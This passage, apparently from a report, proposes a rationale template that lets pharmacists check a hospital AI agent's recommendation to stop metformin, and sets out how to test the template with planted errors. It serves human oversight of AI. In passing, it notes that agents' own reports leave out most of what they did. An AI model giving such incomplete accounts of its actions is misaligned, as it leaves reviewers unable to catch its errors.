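The link matters because rules change. In 2016, the FDA concluded that metformin was safe for people with mild kidney impairment and some with moderate impairment, and relaxed a label that had warned against it more broadly. In *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)*, an interview published by the US institute for diabetes and kidney disease (NIDDK), a practising clinician reports still seeing patients who could benefit from the drug but are steered away from it. An agent trained on decades of medical text could easily make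 the same mistake.

**Assumption.** When the answer was wrong, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study did best with the summary that listed requirements and assumptions. Most of the benefit may have come from the requirements, but two participants found errors through the assumptions.

An agent makes many assumptions, including that the laboratory tested the right man's blood. A useful rule from ODNI is to state an assumption if the argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap in the information. "The fall is lasting" meets both conditions.

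**What was not checked.** No trial has tested this line, but the theoretical case for it is strong, because the pharmacist can't learn from the patient's record what the agent failed to open. Users also want this information. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, every participant complained that the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the search was complete.

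An agent leaves countless things unchecked, so the rule should determine which ones the rationale lists. Software could search the agent's log for each condition in the label. Under the label, patients should temporarily stop metformin for contrast scans and while surgery restricts their food and fluids. A man who has just had a fall may need an operation, so the rationale includes the surgery schedule next to the imaging schedule.

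This line is only for information the agent couldn't access, which excludes schedules it could have opened. If the same item repeatedly appears there, the hospital knows what to give the agent access to next.

**Strongest reason against.** Le, Miller and colleagues found that people decided more accurately when they saw evidence for and against each hypothesis than when they saw a recommendation. This only partly supports including the line, because the study showed people evidence instead of a recommendation, while a rationale accompanies one. The reason has to be specific to the patient, because a general statement such as "All medicines have benefits and risks" gives the pharmacist nothing to weigh.

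**What would change the recommendation.** This line is the if/then plan from I-PASS. In the hospitals Starmer and colleagues studied, the share of written handovers with good if/then plans rose from 24% to 73%. Nobody knows how much these plans contributed to the reduction in harm, so the case for including this line rests mostly on reasoning. If the pharmacist is unsure about the recommendation, she can use the line to decide which test to order.

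**Record.** In the income-guessing experiment by Behzad and colleagues, people who also saw the AI's record on similar cases scored slightly higher than those who saw only the recommendation. Gurney and colleagues report that participants made better decisions without feeling that they understood the system better, so pharmacists might not notice if the line helped them.

The agent's record on similar cases should describe what makes them similar, such as "one low reading", because the pharmacist can't tell what to worry about from "78% accurate" alone. It should also give the counts, because 31 correct out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 88%.

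The rationale has no confidence percentage, because the hospital hasn't checked the agent's calibration on cases like this.

### Ninety-six words with nothing to check

A language model asked to justify the same recommendation could just as easily write this:

> Based on this patient's laboratory results, current medication and overall clinical picture, the safest course is to stop metformin. His age, recent fall and declining renal function make continuing it a significant and avoidable risk. The kidneys clear metformin, and when they no longer filter effectively, it can accumulate and lead to lactic acidosis, which is rare but can be fatal. Older adults are particularly vulnerable, especially during an acute admission, when their condition can change quickly. Stopping metformin is consistent with established prescribing guidance.

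This is also 96 words long, and most of it is true. The label confirms that the kidneys remove metformin and that people over 65 are at greater risk, but the pharmacist learned this years ago. The parts about this patient contain no number, date or source, and the pharmacist can't check "careful consideration". The recommendation is "consistent with established prescribing guidance", but halving the dose would be too. The text doesn't mention the hold on tonight's dose.

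A hospital manager comparing the two might well prefer this one, which reads like a letter from a specialist.

### An outdated kidney result

Suppose the man's eGFR dropped to 38 on 11 March, during a short illness, and recovered to 58 by August. It was 57 this morning and no scan is planned, so he should stay on metformin. The agent mistakes the March result for the latest one and recommends stopping the drug. The error is realistic, since Starmer and colleagues note that outdated information is very common even in handovers between doctors.

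In the line-by-line rationale, the deciding fact now reads "eGFR *38, 11 Mar, 07:15*; previously *58, 4 Aug*". The current result is almost nine months old, and the "previous" one is more recent. The wording of the fluent version stays the same.

| Version | Steps until the error is visible | What prompts the pharmacist to look |
|---|---|---|
| Line by line, software copies the date from the laboratory record | 1: read the date | The date itself |
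| Line by line, agent writes "3 Dec" by mistake | 2: open the linked result, read its date | Nothing, unless she opens links routinely |
| Fluent | 4: open the patient's record, go to the laboratory results, find the latest eGFR, compare it with August's | Nothing |

In each case, she would take one more step to confirm her suspicion or decide what to do instead. The number of steps matters less than whether she has a reason to take them. Four steps might take half a minute, but a pharmacist who has no reason to doubt the recommendation won't take them.

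The middle row shows why software should copy values, dates and links directly from the record, and why the language model should write only the parts that need judgement. The date is the most useful detail in the rationale, but if the model retypes it, the supervisor has to verify it.

An outdated result is also the kind of error this format exposes best. If the agent had overlooked liver disease in the admission note, neither version would reveal it. The line-by-line version might even do more harm, because disclosing the two schedules could lead the reader to assume that it lists every gap.

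### When both options are defensible

With a genuine eGFR of 38, the decision is a judgement call again, but the rationale for stopping gives halving only half a sentence. The agent should instead make the best case for each option:

> Should metformin be stopped or the dose halved? The decision is needed before the 18:00 dose, which is already on hold. The deciding fact is his eGFR, which fell from *58 on 4 Aug* to *38 on 3 Dec at 06:40*. The *drug label* rule for an eGFR below 45 is to weigh benefit against risk. The case for stopping is that his kidneys may still be getting worse and the drug could build up. The case for halving is that metformin is controlling his blood sugar, and *guidance* accepts 1,000 mg a day at this eGFR. I haven't checked the imaging or surgery schedules, and if he is due a contrast scan, metformin has to be stopped. A repeat eGFR tomorrow would help decide. In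 40 similar cases, reviewers stopped metformin in 22 and halved the dose in 18.

The assumption is now part of the disagreement, since the choice depends largely on whether the kidneys are still getting worse. The record now gives a 22 to 18 split to show that the experts were divided, because "Reviewers agreed in 31 of 40" would suggest that there was a right answer.

The evidence for this version is the trial in which analysts mostly adopted whichever option their agent favoured. That trial showed the problem but didn't test this remedy. The agent can still favour an option by arguing for it better or putting it first. A hospital could test the effect of order by randomising which argument comes first. If pharmacists chose stopping 70% of the time when it came first and 50% when it came second, the order would be influencing their patients' treatment.

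Someone also has to decide which cases are judgement calls. The agent is a poor choice because it may not notice that it has passed over an alternative. The hospital's pharmacists could instead list these cases, such as metformin for a patient with an eGFR between 30 and 44, and have the software apply the list.

### When the agent has already acted

The agent has put tonight's dose on hold, so the pharmacist has to decide both whether the man should miss tonight's tablet and whether he should stop taking metformin. She might reasonably keep the hold, order a repeat test and leave the decision about stopping metformin until tomorrow.

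"Already on hold" is enough to alert her but not to tell her what happens if she rejects the recommendation. A fuller opening would be:

> Tonight's 18:00 metformin has been on hold since 14:12. Rejecting this recommendation does not lift the hold. *Lift it* before 18:00.

These lines give the action, its time, what happens by default, how to undo it, and the deadline for doing so. Software should produce them from the log, because agents' own reports leave out most of what they did. Nobody has tested the wording on supervisors.

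The reject button could lift the hold, as users expect, or give them the option to lift it, which would be better than a warning.

### Length and order

The pharmacist reads about 250 words a minute, so a 96-word rationale takes her 23 seconds. That leaves 37 seconds of her minute, enough to open a laboratory result but probably not to phone the radiology department. A 200-word rationale would leave her 12 seconds.

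Longer explanations are sometimes better. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than with an answer a third as long, though they weren't limited to a minute. In the 2014 I-PASS study, doctors included more of the required information without taking significantly longer, presumably because they left out other things. Our 120-word limit is a guess based on reading speed, and a hospital whose staff have five minutes per case should try a longer version.

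If only 40 words fit on the screen, the rationale should keep the action, the dated fact and what the agent didn't check. The pharmacist can't guess these, but she knows the rule and the usual arguments about metformin. If the "not checked" line would be empty, the agent should instead say what it did check, for example "Imaging and surgery schedules checked: nothing planned", because some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants distrusted short or empty lists of assumptions.

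The order of the lines is harder to settle, because leading with the action saves time but anchors the reader on the agent's answer. One participant in the second Microsoft study suggested putting unverified requirements somewhere prominent and sorting assumptions by importance. On that principle, "Not checked: imaging schedule" should move up to just below the action whenever a scan would reverse the recommendation.

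### Before or after the supervisor decides

Cognitive forcing has had mixed results with professionals, so a hospital might reserve it for judgement calls and cases where the agent has a weak track record.

The software could show the rationale in two steps. The pharmacist would first see the deciding fact, the rule and what the agent didn't check, and choose "stop", "halve" or "continue". The software would then show the recommendation, the arguments and the record. She would have the agent's help in finding the facts but make her choice before seeing its conclusion, and this would take only one extra click.

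This split is untested, and it wouldn't make her view fully independent. The agent has still chosen which fact to call decisive, and seeing an eGFR of 38 beside a rule about low eGFR strongly suggests the answer.

A rationale also has no equivalent of the last step of I-PASS, in which the receiver repeats the main points back. Starmer and colleagues' programme raised the share of handovers in which this was done well from 31% to 83%. Software could ask the pharmacist which fact decided the matter for her. Her answer is more informative if she gives it before the recommendation appears, because after reading the agent's reasons she would probably just repeat them, as the analysts did.

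### Testing a template before use

A hospital can test a template with its own pharmacists in an afternoon or two, using past cases and planted errors. It should compare at least three versions: the bare recommendation, the fluent text and the line-by-line rationale.

Each pharmacist should use all three versions, but on different cases, with the cases rotated so that every case appears in every version. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues balanced the two screens in their third study in a similar way. They let participants search the web and suspect that this reduced the difference between the screens, since people could redo the task themselves. The pharmacists should therefore have their normal access to the patient's record, but only the minute they normally have for each case.

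The planted errors should be of several kinds, because each line can expose only some of them:

| Planted error | Line that could expose it |
|---|---|
| The kidney result is nine months old | Deciding fact |
| The agent applies a rule from before 2016 | Rule |
| The agent treats a temporary dip as permanent | Assumption |
| A contrast scan is booked for tomorrow, and the agent recommends halving the dose | Not checked |
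| The agent has put the wrong drug on hold | Action |
| The agent overlooked liver disease in the admission note | None |

The last row tests whether a careful-looking rationale makes people complacent. If pharmacists catch this error less often with the template than with the bare recommendation, the template is doing harm that could go unnoticed because of its successes elsewhere.

Suppose 12 pharmacists each judge 25 cases per version, and five of the 25 contain a planted error. That takes each pharmacist 75 minutes and yields 60 judgements of planted errors per version. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 75% requires about 58 per version. The hospital would need somewhat more because judgements by the same person aren't independent, and far more to compare the kinds of error separately.

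Besides errors caught and time taken, the hospital should record how many correct recommendations the pharmacists reject. An error should count as caught only if the pharmacist identifies what is wrong, since someone who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The pharmacists' confidence is also worth recording, because the Microsoft team's new screen made people more confident when they missed errors. The hospital can leave out ratings of helpfulness.

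Suppose pharmacists catch 24 of 60 errors with the bare recommendation, taking 30 seconds per case, and 42 of 60 with the template, taking 48 seconds. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong in practice, 1,000 recommendations contain 20 errors. The pharmacists would catch 14 of them with the template instead of 8, but would spend five more hours on the reviews, or 50 minutes per extra error caught. That is worthwhile if the errors are dangerous. But if the template also led them to reject an extra 2% of the correct recommendations, about 20 patients would lose a correct decision, while only six more would avoid a wrong one.

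The hospital could test which optional lines are worth keeping by randomly including or omitting each one in every case. Every case then contributes to the estimate for every line, so the lines don't need separate experiments. The "not checked" line should be the priority, because the argument for it is strong and nobody has tested it.

The catch rates will be higher than in daily work, because one case in five contains an error, the pharmacists know they are being tested, and the session ends before they get bored. The hospital should repeat the measurement with occasional planted errors once the agent is in use, and again after a few months, when the pharmacists have read the same eight headings several thousand times.
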